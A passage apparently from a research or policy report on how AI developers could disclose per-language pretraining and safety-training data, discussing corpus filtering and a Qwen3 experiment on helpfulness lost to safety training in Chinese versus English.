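|---|---|
| Amount of distinct text after filtering, number of passes over it, and share that is machine-translated | Pretraining scarcity, without relying on a language's share of the web |
| Number of harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered in safety training, and who or what wrote them | Safety-data scarcity |
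| The tokenizer and the mix of text used to build it | Tokenizer cost |
| Any separate filters that block prompts or replies | Whether the model itself refused |

The figures have to describe the data the model was actually trained on. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list the number of web documents for the 40 largest languages in their multilingual collection, from 605 million in Russian to 8 million in Latvian. But for 20 of the languages, including Russian, they kept only the best 10% or 33% of documents, so comparing Russian with Hindi from the list alone would be misleading. An outsider could work out the real amounts from the published scripts, and could also count the refusals in each language, because the fine-tuning examples are public too.

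Unless developers disclose how much safety training they did in each language, researchers have to guess. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B, the loss of helpfulness was much smaller in Chinese than in English, but in Alibaba's own Qwen3-32B the losses were almost equal. They attribute the difference to extra Chinese safety training at Alibaba. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size, and only Alibaba can confirm the explanation.

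Even complete figures on how much data each language gets would only show correlations, because developers don't choose at random which languages get more. A developer could provide stronger evidence by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether the safety data includes, say, Swahili, and letting outsiders test both. Developers who won't release such models could run the outsiders' prompts themselves and publish the replies.
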